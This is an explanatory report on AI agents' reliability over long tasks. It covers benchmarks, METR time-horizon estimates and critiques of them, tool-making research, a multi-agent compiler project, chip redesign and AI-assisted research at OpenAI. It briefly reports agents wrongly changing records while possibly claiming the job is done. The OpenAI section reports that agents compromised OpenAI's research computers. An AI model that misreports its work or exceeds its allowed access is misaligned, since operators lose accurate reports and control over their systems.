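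When the conversation ends, a program checks the company's records. The agent passes only if it made every required change and no others, but it may take any route to that result. In 30 of the tasks, the final message must also meet some requirements. The software resets all the records between attempts, so one run can't affect the next.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
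| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by 9 points on average success and by 30 points on consistent success. A company that compared only the averages would badly underestimate the difference between the two models.

Claude Opus 5's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. It solved nearly half the tasks in all 20 attempts, and succeeded in about 36% of attempts at the rest. If it had its average 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, was much less predictable. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but also failed at least once on most of those. Trying again would help such a model only if somebody could recognise a good result and undo the effects of a bad one.

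A newer model wasn't always better. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, below the 65.4% of the older GPT-5.4.

The number of actions in a task didn't determine how hard it was. This table compares it with the average success of the 14 models that Li and colleagues tested without extra training:

| Business | Actions per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 4.4 | 58.8% |
| Car insurer | 4.7 | 33.2% |
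| Consulting firm | 5.8 | 36.2% |
| Bank | 6.7 | 37.4% |
| Travel company | 8.8 | 39.6% |

The travel tasks were the second easiest, although they would have been the hardest if every action had carried the same risk. The insurer's tasks were the hardest, despite being almost as short as the shop's. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with ordinary shopping procedures.

The records of failed runs support the idea that recovering from problems is a large part of reliability. In 80% of them, on average, the main visible problem was that the agent hadn't recovered from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. The share was 97% for GPT-6 Astra and 96% for Claude Opus 5. These labels are based on signs in the records, which don't always reveal the cause. A run with a failed search, for example, might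 have gone wrong for another reason.

Another 10% of failures, on average, came from agents that changed the records incorrectly without getting an error message. The figure was 2% for Claude Opus 5 and 28% for the older o3-pro. These failures are more worrying for whoever runs the system, because the agent may report that the job is done.

Li and colleagues raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8% by training it with a reward for runs that passed all the checks. The trained model is about level with GPT-6 Astra, given the margins of error.

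### What makes a long task hard

Since length is a poor guide to difficulty, it would help to know what a better one is. Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, tested this on 134 tasks for personal assistants, which use 22 simulated services. For each task they recorded which of six complications it contained:

- the work involves several services that depend on one another;
- the starting data is damaged or incomplete;
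- the user leaves part of the goal unstated;
- the agent has to keep stored knowledge up to date;
- something changes while the agent is working;
- the agent has to check that its result still holds after such a change.

Some tasks are harder versions of older ones. For example, an airline booking task might now also involve evidence in emails and a calendar. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, includes tasks in which an agent sets up software. Long and colleagues describe how to make such a task harder with a damaged project, conflicting software versions and a check that the finished service works.

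For three of the stronger models, the complications in a task accounted for 18.6% of the variation in scores between tasks, and its subject area for 9.6%. For two weaker models, the shares were 21.1% and 12.9%. An agent's record on tasks where something changes partway may therefore be more informative than its record in a subject area such as email. But complications and subject area left most of the variation unexplained, so neither is enough to predict whether an agent will complete a particular job.

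The complications changed agents' behavior as well as their scores. Agents did more work when services depended on one another, and they checked and recovered differently when conditions changed during a task. Long and colleagues found that the stronger agents were better at planning, checking the state of the system, recovering from errors, and stopping at the right time.

They ran each task three times and counted a run as a success if it scored above 80%:

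| Model | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded all three times | Hard tasks, at least once | Hard tasks, all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 70.9% | 51.5% | 15.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.4% | 49.3% | 21.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.9% | 53.7% | 10.5% | 5.3% |

Kimi K2.7 Code solved the most tasks at least once, and GPT-5.5 solved the most every time. The differences are only a few tasks, so the order isn't secure. The fall on hard tasks is much larger than the differences between models. There were 19 of these, and GPT-5.5's 5.3% represents a single task. (A task counted as hard if another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had averaged 30% or less on it.)

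### Hours of work in graphical programs

OSWorld 2.0, from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests agents on long tasks in ordinary programs and websites. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an account of a talk by a researcher from the lab, describes 108 tasks that together use 31 websites and a range of professional software. A skilled person needs more than an hour for 69.6% of the tasks, and the median time is about 1.6 hours. Agents take more than 300 steps per task on average, about ten times as many as in the original OSWorld.

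The best system tested in the benchmark's paper completed 20.6% of the tasks. The paper is older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the result doesn't measure what the current leading models can do.

By the simple formula, an agent would need to get about 99.5% of steps right to complete a fifth of 300-step tasks. At 98%, it would complete 0.2% of them. The agent's true error rate per step could be higher than 0.5%, because some errors do no harm and the agent can repair others.

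The result also depends on how much of a task has to be right. Each OSWorld 2.0 task has many checkpoints, with different weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint. The benchmark's own leaderboard also gives partial credit. Suppose a task has ten checkpoints of equal weight, and an agent has an independent 90% chance of passing each. Its average partial score will be 90%, but it will pass all ten only about 35% of the time. Partial credit is a good measure of how useful an agent is to a person who will finish the job, but full completion is the better measure for an agent that works alone.

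### The time horizon

These benchmarks use different tasks and scores, which makes it hard to follow progress over several years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a common scale based on how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each task. It then runs an agent on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

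chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%.

Suppose a model has an eight-hour horizon and b is 1. The table compares its success with that of an agent that has the same horizon and makes errors at a constant rate, as in the calculation at the start of this section.

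| Time a skilled person needs | Logistic curve | Constant rate of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 6% |

The logistic curve allows for more success on very long tasks, which fits the fact that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some 32-hour tasks are routine work that an agent can almost always complete.

On this curve, a model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about five minutes, so the horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace a person for a working day. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs. An agent may finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes, or take longer than the person did.

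METR published its first set of horizons in March 2025. These horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown more than threefold a year. In January 2026, METR revised the tasks and recalculated the horizons of the newer models (METR, 2026). When it combined these with its old estimates for the earliest models, the doubling time stayed the same.

By then, the newest models were close to the limit of what the test could measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need many tasks that it completes and many that it fails. If it fails only a few, a handful of long tasks determines the estimate.

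*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how uncertain the estimates had become. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The leading model then was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally but concluded that the January forecast had been much too low. METR had not measured how long humans take on many of the longest tasks, so those times were guesses.

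By June, the limits of models' abilities had become harder to measure. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model completed some tasks that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests. METR judged that the model was in line with the existing trend, but based this partly on information from Anthropic.

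### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models' abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and its full title adds that these "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks that are far longer than its old ones and tasks that are more open-ended.

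Progress had continued at an exponential rate on tasks whose results can be checked. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

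These figures roughly fit METR's earlier ones. If the figure rose from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it would have doubled about every four months. The comparison is loose because the two estimates come from different sets of tasks, and the first had a very wide margin of error.

The models did worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, a normal part of its own researchers' work, and had its staff score the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. This is a secondhand account, and a design that isn't useful could be worthless or a decent idea that still needs a lot of work. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

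A likely reason for the difference is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works well for code and mathematics, where software can check thousands of attempts. Software cannot check a new research direction in the same way, and people may need months to learn whether it was a good choice. An agent working on such a problem also gets little feedback during the task, so it has few chances to notice an early mistake.

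METR had seen signs of this weakness in June. On an open-ended research problem, Claude Mythos 5 chose the wrong measures of success to focus on and misjudged which information mattered most. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions in the harder software tasks. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

Reliability over long tasks becomes harder to measure as models improve, because better models have to be tested on longer tasks. A task that takes an expert a month is expensive to build, and timing several experts on it takes several months of skilled work. METR can estimate the time instead, but then task length, the basis of its whole scale, is partly guesswork. Open-ended tasks are also hard to score because people have to judge the results, and experts may disagree about what a good result is.

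### How much the horizon can show

People often draw conclusions that the data in the time-horizon chart can't support. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who treat the chart as evidence that human-level AI is near, and company executives who have changed strategy because of it. The tasks cover only programming and AI research, and the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace. METR's own staff have given similar warnings. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph" in several ways.

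A horizon measured on one kind of work may be much too long for another. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, but the best system in a later paper completed only a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, even though the median task in that benchmark takes a person about 1.6 hours.

Critics also argue that METR's original software tasks were tidier than real work. METR had rated each task for "messiness", meaning features that make real jobs harder than well-defined exercises. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have treated this as its main result. This is a good reason to doubt that a model with a one-hour horizon could have done most one-hour office jobs. It is weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because scores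 on messy tasks can rise too, and these scores come from models that are now well out of date.

METR has responded by adding tasks that are more open-ended. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the change but said a fuller understanding would need much more work. The new results partly support the critics, because the models did worst on the tasks where success was hardest to define.

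Another objection is that METR's curve assumes each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with a more flexible curve on 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes.

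Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent progress while models were passing through the easier range may have required only a small gain in ability. Recent horizons are many hours long, so this particular distortion shouldn't explain recent growth. Fithian suggests reading the horizons alongside charts that show how well the scale fits, especially as researchers add longer tasks.

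The human times may also be wrong. METR takes the average time of the people who completed a task and treats it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Including people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of those who succeed understate the difficulty of tasks that some experts fail. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could become 17 or 92.

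The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version. This is expected if the errors are similar for all tasks. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

One possible error that would not cancel out in this way is that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. They would have finished faster than a typical expert, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

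The sharpest disagreement is over how far the horizon applies to work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with the lengths of task that models complete inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these estimates from an index of other benchmarks, so METR's own measurements might give a smaller gap. Differences in the tasks and in what counts as success would also contribute to the gap. Errors in the human completion times alone can't explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

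In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reached a similar result with a more direct test. Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

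## Building tools and whole technical systems

An agent that lacks a suitable tool can often write one, since current models write short programs well. Teams of agents can use the same ability to build a compiler or redesign part of a chip. These larger jobs are harder mainly because the parts also have to work together, rather than because there is more code to write.

### How an agent makes a tool

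Suppose the engineers of an online shop ask an agent every morning which program had the highest error rate overnight. Without a tool for this, the agent has to find the logs, write a query and calculate the rates again each day. It could instead do the following once:

1. notice that it keeps repeating the same calculation;
2. write a function that takes a start and end time and returns each program's error rate;
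3. test the function on a few nights for which it already knows the answer;
4. store it with a name, a description and a list of inputs.

On later mornings the agent only has to find the description and call the function. A mistake at any step can waste the work. If the description is vague, the agent won't find the function again. If it tested the function only on quiet nights, it may not know that the function fails when a log is missing.

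Two projects from 2023 helped establish this approach. Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft, used GPT-4 to write short programs for tasks such as making a pickaxe. It ran each program in the game, used any errors to correct it, and stored it in a library once a separate GPT-4 check confirmed that the task was done. For a new task, it searched the library for programs with similar descriptions, and it could combine old programs into larger ones. To save money, *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM) used an expensive model to write each tool and a cheaper one to use it.

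In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out a drawback of dividing the work this way. The model that writes the tool never has to call it, so nothing pushes it to design inputs that are easy to get right.

### Training one model to write and use tools

Tam and colleagues' method, called SMITH, trains a single model for both jobs by reinforcement learning. In half of the practice tasks, the model sees four solved questions of one kind, such as converting numbers between bases. It has to write a Python function that solves such questions, and a schema for the function. A recent copy of the model then tries to answer 16 new questions with the function. These are harder than the four examples, so a function that fits only the easy cases earns little. The main reward is

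build reward = 0.5 (if the code and schema agree) + share of the 16 questions answered correctly

A function that leads to 12 correct answers therefore earns 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. An answer counts only if it came from a successful call, so the model can't earn the reward by reasoning in words instead of calling its function. A judge model also scores the code and the schema separately.

In the other half of the tasks, the model answers a question with a stored tool. It sees the schemas of one relevant tool and two irrelevant ones, but not their code, so a confusing schema leads to wrong calls even if the code is correct.

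The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 13 kinds of puzzle and calculation, and tested it on ten other kinds:

| Method | Accuracy on new kinds of task | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words, without tools | 55.7% | 3,206 |
| LATM, same small model | 58.3% | 174 |
| LATM, model with 30 billion parameters | 74.1% | 405 |
| CRAFT, which builds a searchable tool library | 76.5% | 418 |
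| SMITH | 79.9% | 100 |

SMITH's lead over CRAFT is small given that its own score varied by about two points between repeated evaluations. CRAFT did better on games (89.5% to SMITH's 63.7%), while SMITH did better on logic (74.2% to CRAFT's 27.4%). SMITH's reduction in output tokens is much clearer, although it used about 490 more input tokens per question than reasoning without tools.

When Tam and colleagues trained a writer and a user separately, the pair scored 58.9% on the new tasks, against 78.3% for the full SMITH method in the same comparison. Without the judge's scores, SMITH reached 67.8%, so joint training probably accounts for only part of the difference.

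The tools also worked for other models. SMITH's tools raised the score of a model with 350 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of SMITH's model, from 11.6% to 42.9% on the new tasks. A model with 30 billion parameters did slightly better with SMITH's tools (74.5%) than with tools it wrote itself (71.9%), and much better on questions about tables with up to 5,000 rows (38.8% against 0.7%).

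All the training tasks had exact answers that a program could check, and each tool was a single function. A tool that restarts servers or changes customers' orders is harder to practise with, because the effects of a wrong call are still there on the next attempt.

### When a tool costs more than it saves

Making a tool is worthwhile only if the agent will use it often enough:

uses needed to break even = cost of making the tool ÷ (cost of the job without it − cost with it)

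In the test above, SMITH's tools saved about 3,100 output tokens per question compared with reasoning in words. If a tool took 30,000 output tokens to write and test, it would save that many after ten questions. But if the agent could already do the job in 300 tokens, a 100-token call would save only 200, and the tool would need 150 uses to save 30,000.

The formula leaves out some drawbacks of storing tools. Each stored tool makes the library slower to search and can add to the agent's token use, as in Ke and colleagues' test of GPT-5 with a full catalogue. Someone also has to update the tool when the system changes.

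A faulty tool can be worse than none. An agent that recalculates the shop's error rates every day may get them wrong on Monday and right on Tuesday, but a stored function that divides by the wrong total will give the engineers wrong rates every morning, and they may trust it more because its answers are consistent. If a job comes up only once a year, or its details change each time, it is usually better for the agent to do the work directly than to build a tool.

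### Why correct parts can fail together

The builders of a large system have to divide the work, define the interfaces between the parts, and test the parts together. An interface is an agreement about what passes between two parts. It covers the names and format of the data, the units, and what each part should do when the other fails.

Suppose one agent writes an online shop's cart and another writes its payment service. The cart sends prices in cents, but the payment service expects dollars. Each agent tests its own part with the unit it assumed, so both sets of tests pass. When a customer places a $20 order, the cart sends 2,000 and the payment service charges $2,000. Each part is correct by its own definition, so only a test that runs both together can reveal the mismatch.

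A schema that stated the unit would have prevented that mistake, but schemas rarely cover how parts behave under stress. Suppose the web server calls an order service, which calls an inventory service, which calls the database, and each caller makes up to four attempts. If the database stops answering, a single click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to it. Each retry rule looks sensible on its own, but together they can cause the kind of failure that Farahbakhsh and colleagues described.

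The number of possible interfaces also grows faster than the number of parts. With n parts there are

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

possible pairs, which is 10 for five parts and 1,225 for 50. Designers keep the real number down by letting each part communicate with only a few others. The choice of where to divide a system therefore affects how much can go wrong later.

*ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) built practice environments for agents from records of real tool calls. Its software linked two tools if the second had used a value that the first returned, if both had acted on the same object, or if the second had succeeded after the first failed. Training on these observed links produced clearly better agents than training on links that a language model had judged plausible. *ToolSpace* also made harder versions of two benchmarks, with tasks that cross more environments, and the scores of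 seven leading models fell by up to 38.2 points. The harder tasks also needed more tool calls, so crossing more environments may explain only part of the drop.

Most coding benchmarks test little of the ability to build a whole system, because they start with one that already exists. In SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, an agent must write a patch that fixes a bug or adds a feature in an existing program. The tasks often require changes to several files, which makes them harder than those of the original SWE-bench, and at its release the best models solved less than a quarter of them. That result predates all the current leading models. Even a perfect score would not show whether an agent can divide a system into parts well, because each program's developers had already done that.

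### How 16 agents built a compiler

One way to test those decisions is to ask for a complete system, such as a compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes asking each model in Anthropic's Claude 4 series to build one. The early Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

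In early 2026, Carlini had 16 agents running Opus 4.6 write a compiler. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three processor families, as well as several databases and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access, though the model's training data probably included the code of existing compilers.

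No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. The agent then did the work, merged it with the others' changes and deleted the file. Some agents had ongoing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to divide among the agents, but it failed when they reached Linux, which is one enormous test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

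A 99% pass rate didn't prevent this, because errors accumulate over the files of a large program as they do over the steps of a long task. If a compiler had a 99% chance of translating each file correctly, it would translate every file in a 1,000-file program correctly about once in 23,000 attempts.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to help the agents make progress again. A test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the test program switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. Halving the selection each time can find one miscompiled file among 1,000 in about ten builds. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files.

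The remaining failures included pairs of files that worked when the new compiler translated either one alone, but failed when it translated both. A mistake in handling registers, the processor's small temporary stores, could cause this. Suppose the new compiler fails to restore a register at the end of file A. The program still works if GCC translates file B, because GCC's version doesn't need that register, but the new compiler's version does and reads the wrong value. A set of 1,000 files has 499,500 possible pairs, so testing every pair to find such a fault would be impractical.

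The finished compiler had several remaining defects:

- With all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all of GCC's turned off.
- Its own assembler and linker, the programs that complete the translation, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration.
- On x86 processors, Linux starts with a piece of code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' version took more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for this step.
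- It builds many projects but not all.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations and didn't fully succeed. New features and bug fixes kept breaking code that had worked before, and automatic tests of every change reduced the breakage but didn't prevent it. Opus 4.6 is now several generations old, so the list shows the limits as of February 2026, not the current ones.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). Lattner thinks that AI automates the writing of code, which makes the design and long-term care of a program matter more.

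### Games rebuilt from the finished product

Companies usually sell games as machine instructions and keep the source code private. Decompiling a game means writing source code that reproduces it. The strictest form is matching decompilation, in which the new source code must compile into exactly the same bytes as the original. A program can check this one function at a time, without human judgement.

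The original program also fixes every interface in advance: which functions exist, which ones call which, and what passes between them. Agents can work on thousands of functions separately without first agreeing on a design. The compiler agents couldn't divide their work this way when they reached Linux. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the recent speed of decompilation partly to having an answer to check against, and lists Photoshop and bank mainframes among the current targets.

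*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of using agents to try to recreate a popular shooting game in a stable and complete form. Heumann doesn't name the game, but Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies it as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009). The article also reports that 83% of the functions match the original byte for byte. The other 17% aren't necessarily broken, since different instructions can have the same effect, but someone has to test them another way. The project used over 200 times as many tokens as the compiler.

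Before AI, a group of volunteers could spend years reverse engineering a moderately large video game. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a website where such volunteers shared tools and tracked their progress, announced its closure in October 2026. Its administrator, who uses the name Encounter, wrote that models such as GPT-6 Astra can greatly speed up the work when people guide them and review their code.

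Encounter also described problems the check misses. The site used to show what percentage of each game volunteers had matched, which kept them motivated. According to Encounter, some people now spend tokens just to raise that number, and others have rushed out barely working versions of unfinished projects for new machines. Identical bytes prove that a function does what the original did, but not that the new source code is readable, and a version for a new machine has no original to match.

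### Redesigning parts of a chip

Chip designers judge a circuit by its power, performance and area, or PPA. Power is the electricity it uses, performance is how fast it works, and area is how much silicon it takes up, which affects the chip's cost. Improving one often makes another worse. For instance, a designer can speed up a calculation by adding a second copy of the circuit, but this takes up more space and uses more power.

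Designers can combine the three measures in different ways. One simple version is

PPA score = performance ÷ (power × area)

If a new design is 3% faster, uses 5% less power and is 5% smaller, its score rises by about 14%, because 1.03 ÷ (0.95 × 0.95) is about 1.14. A 12% reduction in area alone would raise the score by nearly as much.

*AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes results that OpenAI published in November 2026 from using its models on its own AI chip, Jalapeño, and on AMD's processor designs. The models rewrote some of the code that describes the circuits of AMD's flagship graphics processor. This improved PPA (power, performance and area) by up to 14% in key modules that AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. OpenAI estimates that the work achieved about a year's normal progress in less than five months. AMD put some of the changes into a chip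 design that it recently sent for manufacturing, and saved others for later products. The gains were below 10% on key modules of AMD's next flagship central processor.

The 14% figure is the best result on individual modules, although the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, applies it to the whole design. If a module takes up 10% of a chip and shrinks by 14%, the whole chip shrinks by 1.4%. 快科技's *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026) notes that the figure doesn't mean the processor will run 14% faster, and that OpenAI hasn't said how much of the improvement came from power, performance or area.

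Software from Synopsys, a company that makes chip-design tools, verified that the rewritten circuits behaved like the originals. As with the games, the old version was the standard for correct behavior. Testing every input would be impractical even for a small circuit. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion pairs a second. Chip designers therefore also use programs that prove mathematically that two circuits are equivalent.

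OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design of the Jalapeño chip in early 2025. 凤凰网科技 reports that one redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15% at the same speed. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced logic area by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and about 10% in its matrix unit. Engineers confirmed the improvements on the manufactured chip, which makes this stronger evidence than the AMD figures.

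All of that work improved circuits that people had designed. OpenAI also tested its models on designing a processor core from a specification. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes another attempt, in which a harness called Design Conductor turned a 219-word specification into a processor layout in 12 hours. RISC-V is an open standard for the instructions that a processor accepts, and the design's behaviour matched the standard's reference simulator. Like the compiler, the design is complete and largely correct but inefficient, with an estimated speed about that of a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011. Nobody has manufactured it, and the layout relies on an academic model of a production process.

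### How much depends on the check

The agents in these projects could quickly check whether a piece of their work was right without asking a person, in most cases because a finished version already existed (GCC, the original game or the old circuit). The evidence is therefore much stronger for rebuilding and improving systems than for inventing them.

The compiler project comes closest to a controlled comparison. The agents always had a reliable test for Linux, which was whether it built and ran, but they got stuck when that was their only test. The same model finished the task once the agents could use a comparison with GCC to find which files were at fault. The comparison gave them a way to check small pieces, which they had lacked, and it also let 16 agents work at the same time.

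Agents can learn from a good check that they have failed without learning what to try next. It was obvious whether the start-up code fitted into 32 kilobytes, but Opus 4.6 never got it to fit. The speed of compiled code is also easy to measure, and Carlini assigned one agent to improve it, but the code remained slower than GCC's unoptimised output.

Other goals, such as making a program easy to change, have no quick check. Carlini had an agent criticise and improve the compiler's structure, but judged the final code far below an expert's standard. This may have caused the frequent breakages near the end. Tests of a program's current behaviour can't detect that its code is hard to change, which becomes apparent when somebody tries to add a feature.

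The tests of AI systems that models designed for METR are a purer example, because the models had no existing answer to compare their designs with. METR's staff reportedly considered none of the tests useful. The missing check may not explain the failure, since designing a good test may also be harder than rebuilding a program. Still, the result suggests that agents' success on compilers and circuits is weak evidence of how well they will do when nobody can quickly tell a good design from a bad one. Carlini, who used to look for security flaws in large companies' products, has a related worry that programmers will see the tests pass and release software that no person has examined.

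## What these abilities do to the speed of AI research

Companies that train AI models now give much of the work to agents, so each model can help build the next. How much this speeds up research depends on which parts of the work agents do well. The parts affect one another, so a large gain in one may speed up the whole only a little.

### Research as an interacting system

To train a model, a company feeds data through training code that runs on thousands of chips. Evaluations, which are tests of the partly trained model, show whether it is improving. Serving code runs the model for users and also produces the practice attempts it learns from in reinforcement learning.

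Training usually proceeds in steps, and every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next. If one chip in 10,000 slows to half speed, the others wait for it and the run takes about twice as long. Failures are also common at this scale. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure about every 4.4 hours.

Faults in other parts can be harder to trace. Suppose a change to the serving code cuts off long answers. During reinforcement learning, the model then gets no reward for long solutions, so it learns to write short ones, and its mathematics scores fall. The researchers may blame the data they added that week. A faulty evaluation can do more damage, because it may lead researchers to keep a change that made the model worse.

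According to OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, a failure at any step of research "can constrain the entire loop". In its example from July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research computers. The company temporarily shut down one service, which ran the containers used for training, and computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work.

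Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides this work into six phases and more than 60 tasks. The last column of this table is an interpretation, not part of Epoch AI's list:

| Phase | What it includes | Ability it most depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, how to share out resources | Predicting which change will help |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Designing a part that fits the rest |
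| Build | Code and datasets | Writing code and tools |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Noticing and finding faults |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment | Explaining a result |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Reporting accurately |

Epoch AI's staff rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Epoch AI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective and warns that a list of tasks based on how people work now could miss progress if AI systems do research differently.

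### What agents did at OpenAI

Some of the evidence in OpenAI's September report is more informative than the rest. The most widely quoted figure is that, by mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, agents worked less in total than people did. A researcher could reach the August figure by running four agents for a little over six hours a day.

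Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day. But the figure measures how long agents run, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that output rises in proportion to running time. An agent that spends an hour repeating a failed search adds as much to the total as one that spends an hour finding a serious bug. A better agent could lower the figure by finishing sooner.

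The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot too, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

The fall in requests for human help is better evidence of how well agents understand OpenAI's systems. Several teams held sessions to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers whose experiments are stuck have a strong reason to ask for help, so the most likely explanation is that agents now solve many of these problems. Better infrastructure could also have reduced the number of problems.

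OpenAI also measured success by having an AI agent review researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the task succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. These may include many open-ended tasks, where agents tend to do worse, so the reported success rates could be too high for research as a whole.

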